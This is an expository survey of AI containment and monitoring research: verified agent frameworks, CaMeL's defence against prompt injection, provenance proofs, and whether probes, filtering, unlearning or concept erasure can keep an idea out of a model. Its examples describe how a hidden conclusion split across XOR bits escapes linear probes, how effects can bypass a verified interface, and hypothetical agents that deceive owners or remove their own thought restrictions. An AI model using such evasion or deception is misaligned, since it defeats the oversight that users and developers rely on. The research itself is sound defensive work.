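For digital actions, developers can often avoid modelling the world by forbidding the action itself. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove that an agentic framework enforces such limits whatever the language model does. The framework is the software that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

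The proof assumes that the model's output reaches the framework as a typed action, a value in a fixed format such as "read the file at this path". It models the AI as a procedure with no code that may return any value of this type, so the verification tool, Dafny, must account for every possible value at every step. This treatment of an unknown component is called havoc. The budget proof treated prices the same way.

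The proof compares two state machines. One is a short specification that obeys the policy by design. The other describes what the framework's code does. A policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before a step, the action that the AI asked for, the event that the framework emits to the outside and the state afterwards. Moon and Varshney's theorem needs two things:

1. In the specification, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
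2. Every step of the framework has a matching step in the specification, with the same action and a corresponding event, and if the step in the specification satisfies the policy, so does the step in the framework.

The conclusion follows by induction. For any run of the framework, with any AI, the specification has a run that starts from a matching state and takes the same actions at each step. Every step of the specification's run satisfies the policy, so every step of the real run does too. If the AI asks for something forbidden, the framework emits an event that has no effect.

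Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They proved that its main loop reads only files inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. They describe the proof as the first of its kind for an agentic framework.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two small agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the code. A model that can read the code may write a specification that just describes what the code does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney generated the safety property in a step that had no access to the code.

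After all this, the guarantee still depends on a trusted base:

- the policy itself
- the definitions that link states and events in the specification to those in the framework
- the small pieces of code that turn the model's raw text into a typed action
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler
- the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface

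The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, its training or its prompts, so a more capable model can't break it by choosing cleverer actions. This is an advantage over methods that rely on the model's good behaviour.

The theorem can't establish the last assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach the network or the disk another way, perhaps through a bug in Python or the operating system, the proof doesn't cover what happens there. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, and they class sandboxes as tested rather than proved. That classification is fair for the products they name, but a sandbox built on seL4 could rest partly on proofs.

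One of their experiments shows how a policy can fail without anyone noticing. The template for the safety property had fields for certain kinds of effect, and the second agent had effects that didn't fit them. When the model that wrote the property could read the code, it left the relevant field empty. The property then required only that every recorded effect of a certain kind be permitted, which was true because the system never recorded any. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three extra checks designed to catch worthless specifications. The model without access to the code renamed the effects to fit the template, and its property had real content.

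For open-ended systems, the range of actions the interface permits matters most. PocketFlow's interface permits four kinds. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if one of the permitted actions is a general command line, the guarantee is reduced to whatever is true of the command line. An agent that writes and runs code needs something very similar to a command line. The framework can prove that the agent ran code only through the approved tool, but the sandbox in which the tool runs the code has to enforce any limit on what that code does.

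### Following the data

The automaton for the secret file blocks every message after the file has been read. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is more selective because it tracks where each piece of data came from. It mainly protects against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains an attacker's instructions.

In CaMeL, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call any tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If an assistant has read a secret file and then tries to email someone the weather forecast, the interpreter can allow it, because nothing in the email came from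 the file. To guarantee secrecy, the labels have to follow decisions as well as data. If the assistant sends the forecast only when the file contains a certain word, the email reveals something about the file without quoting it.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Some tasks are hard to plan before reading the data. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email says, the first model can't write the program, because the instructions are in the text it isn't allowed to read.

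In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that a monitor applies while an agent runs. Each rule specifies an event, such as an attempt to delete a file, then a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. Wang and colleagues report that the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, with delays of a few milliseconds. That figure measures blocked actions rather than completed tasks, so it can't be compared with CaMeL's.

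AgentSpec makes it easy to add a rule after something goes wrong, but it guarantees at most that the written rules are enforced. CaMeL's design prevents a whole class of attacks, as long as its interpreter and policies are correct. Moon and Varshney's proof covers the code that enforces the rules, which the other two do not formally verify, but so far only for a tiny framework with simple rules. Developers could combine these approaches, for instance by proving that an interpreter like CaMeL's applies its labels correctly.

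### Permitted text can still do harm

These limits all apply to actions that a program can recognise. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee, because judging them means interpreting what a text says. Suppose the shopping agent stays within its budget of 10 units but falsely tells its owner that a cheaper product is dangerous, or persuades the owner to raise the budget to 1,000. In either case, the framework emits only the permitted event "show this text to the user", and the proof remains correct.

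A policy can refer to the text, for instance to ban certain words, but there is no formula for deception or harmful advice, because both depend on the reader.

A shield would require adding the reader to the model, but that doesn't help much. If the reader might respond to any text by doing something terrible, then showing any text is unsafe and the shield has to keep the agent silent. In the same way, a car among pedestrians who might do anything is provably safe only when parked. The shield can let the agent write only if someone assumes which texts are harmless to which readers.

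These methods don't limit what the AI thinks, either. Moon and Varshney's proof places no condition on how the model chooses its actions, so it holds even if the model plans a theft at every step. This makes the guarantee robust, but it also means the guarantee can't cover the model's internal states. A monitor that read the model's activations would be a different kind of tool and would need a rule for what to look for.

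### Proving which model replied

A customer who uses an AI system over the internet also has to know that the guarantee applies to the system that is answering. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, solves part of this problem by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without access to the weights. The check would fail if the provider secretly switched to a cheaper model or an attacker altered the text.

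Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that a single graphics processor handled about 110 text fragments per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 fragments is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 fragments with the same model, according to Infobae. Producing the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

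The proof also applies to a slightly unusual version of the model, which covers at most 1,024 fragments of text, uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next fragment. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 replies the model had produced with ordinary arithmetic, none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. So a provider that runs the model in the usual way can't simply add these proofs to its existing replies.

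The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties and to write a slow verifier that accepts only statements the proof covers. The fast verifier meant for everyday use has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test. Help Net Security adds that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Customers also need to get the model's fingerprint from a trusted source other than the provider and check that the proof covers the whole reply.

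Dickson and Ammann both asked how someone who receives a proof can tell that it is about the system in front of them, and FlashProve partly answers this. If an independent laboratory has tested a model, or calculated a bound on how often it gives an unacceptable answer, a customer could use FlashProve to confirm that the same weights produced a given reply. The proof doesn't show which software surrounded the model, so it can't confirm that a budget check or a verified framework was in place. It also doesn't depend on what the reply says, so a false or dangerous reply from the approved model would still have a valid proof.

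## What it means for a system to hold an idea

Budget checks and sandboxes don't restrict what an AI thinks, but some researchers have wanted to restrict that too. The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes one such design. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie would understand materials and technology extremely well, but it would model minds, human or artificial, only in ways on an approved list.

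### Why anyone would want an AI not to think about minds

One aim is to avoid what Bostrom calls mindcrime, meaning moral harm inside an AI's own computations. Yudkowsky explains the worry in *Nonperson Predicates*. An AI trying to predict people accurately will build detailed models of them, and the most accurate model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. If the AI tries out trillions of such models and deletes each one that predicts badly, it may be creating and killing trillions of people.

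Another hope in the Arbital entry is that a genie without detailed models of minds would be unable to manipulate its programmers and would find it harder to improve itself. A further aim, which Yudkowsky has recommended for early advanced systems, is to keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences, such as any that alien civilisations might have built. A sufficiently detailed model of a hostile superintelligence might take over the machine it runs on. Or the AI might work out that such a being would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals, and give in to blackmail by a being it had only imagined. No known task requires thoughts of this kind, so forbidding them seems unlikely to make a system much less useful.

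Forbidding an idea is harder than it looks, because facts are connected. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how to build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. The AI might build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job. Similarly, a good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime must also avoid multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that the AI itself would choose to keep, though he thought an imperfect one might be good enough in practice.

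Arbital concedes that a behaviorist genie would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human, or anything that humans partly affect. If people had to approve each new subject, the genie might ask them about one every second. A comment under the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability, and adds that an AI that becomes dangerous when it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it. A later forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that a capable AI would remove the block. In its story, which it acknowledges is only one scenario, the AI notices that it can't think about alien superintelligences, suspects that they put the block there, and removes it to be safe.

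To prevent mindcrime, Yudkowsky proposed a test he called a nonperson predicate. It returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and it must never give the first answer for something that is a person. In verification terms, the test must be sound but need not be complete. A test that always returns "don't know" qualifies, but it would stop the AI from modelling anything. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no better test.

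### Having, considering, believing and simulating

Suppose the owner of a shopping agent wants a guarantee that it will never think "the owner is easy to trick". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why it isn't enough to know which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the complete thought could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers calls these propositional attitudes. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand, and he wants it to identify these attitudes.

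At least four things could count as thinking X:

- The agent has the concept. Its weights enable it to understand what it would mean for the owner to be easy to trick, even when it is doing something else.
- The agent considers X. The thought is active at a particular moment, perhaps because the owner has asked whether it is true.
- The agent believes X, and relies on it when it reasons and acts.
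- The agent simulates someone who believes X, for example to predict how a scammer would approach the owner.

A ban on having the concept of trickery would make the agent useless at spotting fraud. If the agent were only banned from believing that its owner is easy to trick, it could still reason, "Suppose the owner is easy to trick; what could I sell them?" The behaviorist genie, a proposed AI that avoids modeling minds in detail, is mainly meant to prevent the simulation of minds.

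After choosing one of these, we still need a way to recognise it in a machine. The definition could depend on whether X appears in the agent's written reasoning, in what a probe can read from its activations, in how the agent uses its internal states, or in the best interpretation of the agent as a whole.

### A sentence in the written reasoning

The easiest definition to check is that the agent thinks X when a sentence for X appears in its written reasoning. If someone supplies a list of forbidden sentences, a monitor can search for them and stop the agent before it finishes writing one.

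If a definition counts an agent as holding an idea whenever it writes a certain sentence, such as "the owner is easy to trick", it can include agents that don't agree with the sentence. An agent may copy the sentence from a scammer's email into its notes to warn the owner, or write "it is false that the owner is easy to trick". The definition also misses an agent that writes "the owner never checks prices" and acts on that, or one that reaches the same conclusion in its activations and writes nothing.

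Chalmers points out that written reasoning is convenient to read because it consists of propositions, but that it is often unfaithful to the process that produced the answer. He cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models often give false reasons for their answers. Written reasoning is also likely to be incomplete, and an incomplete record can't guarantee that something never happens.

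### A probe and a split secret

By one definition, an agent thinks X when a probe can read X from its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To train one, researchers might collect activations from cases where X is true and cases where it is false, and train the probe to tell them apart.

This includes too much if the probe, rather than the agent, infers the idea. Suppose the agent has just read the owner's order history, which is full of fake bargains. The agent's activations may preserve the whole history, and a powerful probe could infer from them that the owner is easy to trick, although the agent has not drawn that conclusion. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training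 data can learn any task from them.

If the probe is too simple, it misses things. Suppose a bit *m* is 1 if the agent has concluded that the owner is easy to trick, and 0 otherwise. The agent has reached this conclusion, so *m* = 1. It then tosses a coin, gets *k* = 1, and calculates

*s* = *m* XOR *k* = 1 XOR 1 = 0

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The agent stores *k* and *s* and erases *m*.

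Someone who sees only *k* learns nothing about *m*, because *k* is a coin toss. Someone who sees only *s* = 0 also learns nothing, because *m* and *k* could both be 1 or both be 0, and the coin toss makes *s* = 0 equally likely whether *m* is 1 or 0. But anyone who sees both bits can calculate *k* XOR *s* = 1, which is *m*.

A linear probe, the simplest common kind, can't do this even if it sees both bits. It multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To be right in all four cases, its weights *a* and *b* would have to satisfy:

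| *k* | *s* | *m* | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The two middle rows imply that *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*, and the other two imply that it is at most 2*t*, so no such weights exist. A probe with two ReLUs can compute whether the bits differ, because ReLU(*k* − *s*) + ReLU(*s* − *k*) is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise.

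The agent can also act on *m* without restoring it. For example, it could follow the rule "if *k* and *s* differ, show the owner a fake discount". Its behaviour then depends on *m*, although no single part of its memory contains *m*. This agent would satisfy a specification that checks each part separately.

If the agent sends *s* to a website and deletes its own copy, it no longer holds *m*, but the agent and the website together still do. Whether a system holds an idea therefore depends on where we draw its boundary.

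### With a free choice of decoder, anything encodes everything

Allowing more powerful probes, or decoders in general, creates a new problem because the decoder can supply the secret itself. Suppose we have only *s* = 0. The decoder "XOR with 1" gives *m* = 1, and the decoder "XOR with 0" gives *m* = 0. Likewise, for any string of bits and any message of the same length, there is a key that turns one into the other. So if we may choose the decoder after seeing the state, even the memory of a computer that has never run an AI would count as containing both X and its negation.

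Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in a 1988 argument. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and answers it. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it passes through seven different stages, one for each minute. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we call the rock's odd-numbered stages "A" and its even-numbered stages "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any machine without inputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system carries out every such computation.

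Chalmers replies that the names fit only what the rock happened to do. To carry out a computation, a system must also be one that would go to B if it were in A, even if its surroundings were a little different. The same must hold for states that the system never reached on this occasion.

That isn't quite enough, as Chalmers himself shows. Suppose a system includes a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If we give its states suitable names, the system meets the stricter condition for every machine without inputs. For a machine with inputs, the system needs only the right outputs, a dial and a record of all inputs so far. One of Chalmers's examples is a machine that always outputs 0. Another machine tests whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine counts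 as carrying out the test. Under such a definition, any machine that took in 333 and kept a record of it would be thinking about whether 333 is prime.

Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to match the computation part by part. The computation's state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the computation's rules specify for every combination of values. Very few systems meet this requirement for a complicated computation.

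Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system matches the trace of a program's run. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, examines cases in which one system carries out several different computations at once, which is awkward for the view that the computation determines the mind. Chalmers's demand is natural for verification, because a claim that a system never does something already covers all its possible runs.

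The problem has come up again in research on neural networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the relevant part, they first translate the activations into new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, every network that solves a task passes this test for every algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions that include the network's layers losing no information about the input.

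They also tried the method on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Untrained models can't do this, but they matched the algorithm almost perfectly when the translation was powerful enough. With linear translations, only the fully trained model came close to matching it.

### Simple probes and control tasks

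The proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply if researchers may use only linear decoders. But that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. A linear decoder misses the split secret, for example.

Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own ability to memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random label from the same set. Since these labels have no pattern, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

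| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features.

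Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

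The measure has weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That small gap made the probe look like the least selective in the study, though another test had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, and a more complicated probe adds more bits.

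These methods help keep researchers from finding X where it is absent. A guarantee that a system never thinks X needs protection against the opposite mistake, missing X where it is present. Simpler probes generally make that mistake more likely, and a decoder too simple to raise false alarms will miss the split secret. But a decoder powerful enough to catch every way of hiding X may find X in almost everything.

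### A state that the system uses as X

According to Chalmers, philosophers who study what mental states represent often appeal to information and use. Information means that the state correlates with X, and use means that the state drives further processing and behaviour in a way that makes sense if it represents X. On this definition, the agent thinks X when one of its states meets both conditions.

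Chalmers gives an example in which researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. They found a pattern of activations that indicated a black tile on a certain square and changed it to the pattern for a white tile. The network then made moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence that the network represents the tile's color than a probe alone would give, because it shows that the network relies on the pattern.

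The definition excludes an agent that read the order history without drawing any conclusion from it. It includes the split secret if we count the two bits as one state. But it wrongly includes an agent that predicts how a scammer would approach the owner, because a state for "the owner is easy to trick" shapes the prediction even if the agent believes the opposite.

If a system counts as holding an idea only when its later behaviour depends on that idea, the definition wrongly excludes a thought that the system considers briefly and drops. This may not matter to an owner who is worried about fraud, but it matters for mindcrime, because if an AI simulates a suffering person and then discards the result, the suffering has still happened.

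Tests for use can also go wrong. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a normal English language model. Its activation *g* is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a quantity *n* determines the verb. Suppose the model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive, and that *n* = −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman".

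A researcher who treats *g* + *n* as a single feature can wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If the researcher takes the sentence about the man, changes the sum to 0.5, and leaves *g* − *n* at −0.5, then *g* becomes 0 and *n* becomes 0.5, so the model writes "the man are". The edit created the connection between gender and the verb by changing *n* along with *g*.

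Sutter and colleagues also found features of this kind in real models, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, even though they allowed only linear translations. They conclude that a feature is faithful to the model's own computation only if the model behaves as predicted when the feature is edited, but that passing this test doesn't prove the feature is faithful.

### The best interpretation of the whole system

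We could ask which beliefs and goals make the best sense of the system as a whole, instead of looking for a state that stands for X. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed this approach for people in the 1970s. Davidson's interpreter knows only how the person behaves, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about the person and has to work out what they believe, want and mean.

Behaviour alone is a poor basis for a guarantee about what a system believes. Suppose an agent believes the owner is easy to trick, and its replies to every possible conversation are copied into a huge table. The table behaves exactly like the agent, so judged by behaviour alone it would hold that belief too, although it only looks up replies. An agent that holds the belief but always hides it would count as not holding it.

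Chalmers prefers an interpreter who knows the system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. He proposes a research programme called thought logging, in which a second system would produce a running list of entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" and "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win". A complete log may be impossible. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. And if a system's thoughts sometimes depend on whether a computation halts, no algorithm could always determine them.

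Guaranteeing that an agent never thinks X is less ambitious than logging all its thoughts, because it requires tracking only X. Chalmers criticises probes because researchers have to choose each proposition in advance, but someone who wants to rule out X has already chosen it. The guarantee is also more demanding, because it can't miss a single instance of X. A log that caught 95% of an agent's thoughts would be a major scientific achievement, but it wouldn't show that the agent never thinks X.

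Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer the most practical criteria so far. An internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts and a rephrased sentence gets the same one.
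- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

No single standard is enough to show that a system holds an idea. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The training data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the sentences included "not". Coherence alone can't distinguish "true" from "believed by most Westerners", because both give opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. There is some evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly, since one study found that the direction in a model's activations that indicates truth differed between positive and negative statements about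 cities. It is hard to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief, because nobody knows in general how a model's beliefs should affect its output.

These standards would make a claim that a model believes X much more credible, but they are less helpful for showing that it doesn't believe X. A model can meet them to varying degrees, and researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, whereas "the owner is easy to trick" is a matter of judgement. The standards also concern belief, so a model could meet all of them and still consider or simulate X without believing it.

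Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On this view, if two identical agents have the same activations but one works for Anna and the other for Ben, the first is thinking about Anna and the second about Ben. No inspection of the machines could reveal this difference. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can often use a description that depends only on the system's internal state, such as "the person who gives me orders".

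### A specification that a machine could check

To turn "never thinks X" into something provable, someone has to supply a decoder D, a fixed program that takes a state of the system and returns 1 if that state counts as thinking X and 0 otherwise. The claim is then

D(*q*) = 0 for every state *q* that the system can reach

This is an ordinary invariant, like the claim that *spent* never exceeds 10. Before anyone can write D, they have to settle several things:

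- what X is, described so that D doesn't need facts from outside the system, and which rewordings count as the same thought
- whether the ban covers having the concept, considering X, believing it, wanting it or simulating someone who does
- which activations, text, files and running programs belong to the system, and which of them D must read together
- how long a stretch of the run D examines, since a thought may be spread over many steps
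- what score counts as thinking X, if the evidence comes in degrees
- whether a state counts if the system never uses it

D must also be fixed before anyone looks at the states it will be applied to. Otherwise, D could itself contain the answer, like the key that turns *s* into any message.

If the ban covers only states that the system uses as X, D can't determine from the state alone whether it is banned. Whether the system uses a state as X depends on what it would have done if the state had been different, so the verifier has to compare runs, as it does for secrecy. It also has to specify which changes to the state are fair tests, because the wrong edit can create a connection that wasn't there.

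The reason for the ban should determine most of these choices. If the worry is that a simulated person might suffer, D has to catch simulations whether or not the AI uses the results. If the worry is blackmail by an imagined superintelligence, a passing thought that never influences a decision may be harmless, and the kind of "good enough" exclusion Yudkowsky mentions might suffice.

Like a nonperson predicate, D may flag harmless states, as long as it flags every state that counts as thinking X. A proof that D always returns 0 would then guarantee that the system never thinks X. But showing that D misses no such state requires an argument about what thinking X consists of, which no proof about the program can supply. That argument is trivial for a number such as *spent*, because a programmer decided what the number means, but nobody has one for a thought such as "the owner is easy to trick".

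## Keeping an idea out of a system

Developers could try to keep an agent from ever thinking "the owner is easy to trick" by withholding or removing whatever the thought requires. They could choose what the agent learns from, change its weights after training, or edit its activations while it runs. If this worked, they wouldn't need a decoder that recognises every state in which the agent is having the thought, which nobody has.

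### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that lack knowledge of biological threats. They used a public set of questions about related biology as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compiled a list of specialist terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

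| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests, so the filtered model knew nothing useful when it had to judge each answer separately. It did better when it could see all four options, but multiple-choice tests often contain clues to the right answer. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

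The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million fragments of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

However, the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. In another test, they did well on 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers if the prompt included the abstract each question came from. An agent with web access can find such text itself, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists retrieval tools among the limits on what training alone can guarantee.

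A filter that removes whole documents can also miss a few relevant words in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from short phrases in some of its English training documents. Their filter instead removes individual text fragments. They tested it on medicine, and their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The model trained with fragments removed scored close to chance on two medical exams, and models filtered this way gave answers such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

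Even so, a linear probe on the filtered models' activations could tell whether a text fragment was medical almost as reliably as a probe on unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to distinguish the kinds of text it trained on from the kinds it didn't. Their probes were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to represent whether text is medical but little of its medical content. Whether that counts as having the concept of medicine depends on how we define having a concept.

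O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to misuse. Filtering is even less suited to keeping out the idea "the owner is easy to trick", because it isn't in any training document. The agent would infer it from the owner's order history, using general knowledge about people and bargains that any shopping agent needs.

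### Unlearning

Removing knowledge from a model that already has it is called unlearning. A well-known method, RMU, trains the model further on two sets of texts. On texts about the unwanted topic, the training pushes the model's activations towards a random vector, which is useless to the later layers, while on the other texts it keeps the activations as they were.

A model that has unlearned a subject can score as badly on tests of it as a model trained on filtered data, but the knowledge is much easier to restore. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their largest models needed to match an unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed one-thirteenth as much as the model trained on data with the medical fragments removed, and the gap grew with model size.

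O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar method called circuit breaking. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly made it ineffective, but didn't change what the filtered models knew. If unrelated text can bring the knowledge back, most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights, and circuit breaking had only blocked access to it.

Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it kept models from using the knowledge even when the prompt contained it. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

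### Erasing a concept from the activations

Developers can also leave the weights alone and edit the activations each time the network runs. Unlike filtering and unlearning, this approach comes with a theorem. Let *h* be the list of activations at some point in the network, and let *c* be 1 if a certain concept applies to the current input and 0 if it doesn't. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier predicts *c* from *h* better than a constant guess exactly when

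E[*h* | *c* = 1] = E[*h* | *c* = 0]

In words, the activations must have the same average whether or not the concept applies. "Better" means a lower average loss, where the loss can be any convex function of the classifier's score, such as squared error.

Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a group of inputs is the score it would give to the group's average. If the two groups have the same average, they get the same score on average. When the loss is convex, variation around that score cannot lower the average loss, so the classifier does no better than one that gives every input the same score.

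LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the two averages differ, and reverses the rescaling.

Now suppose *h* consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept is "the signs agree". It applies to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is (0, 0), but not to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose average is also (0, 0). The condition in the theorem already holds, so LEACE changes nothing.

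To check the theorem on this case, take a linear classifier with the score *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, which should be 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they don't. Its squared errors on the four states add up to

2(*w*₀ − 1)² + 2*w*₀² + 4*w*₁² + 4*w*₂²

Any weight on *a* or *b* makes this larger, so the best classifier ignores both and always gives the score 1/2.

But the concept is still there, because the product *ab* is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they don't. This is the split secret again, with −1 in place of 0, and two ReLUs in the next layer can recover the concept.

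Even a linear classifier can beat a constant guess on these states if we count right answers instead of measuring a convex loss. The rule "the signs agree if *a* + *b* is more than 1" is right for three of the four states, while a constant guess is right for two.

Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to every layer in turn. This would remove the difference in averages at the output of the two ReLUs, but a later layer could still encode the concept in a form like *ab*.

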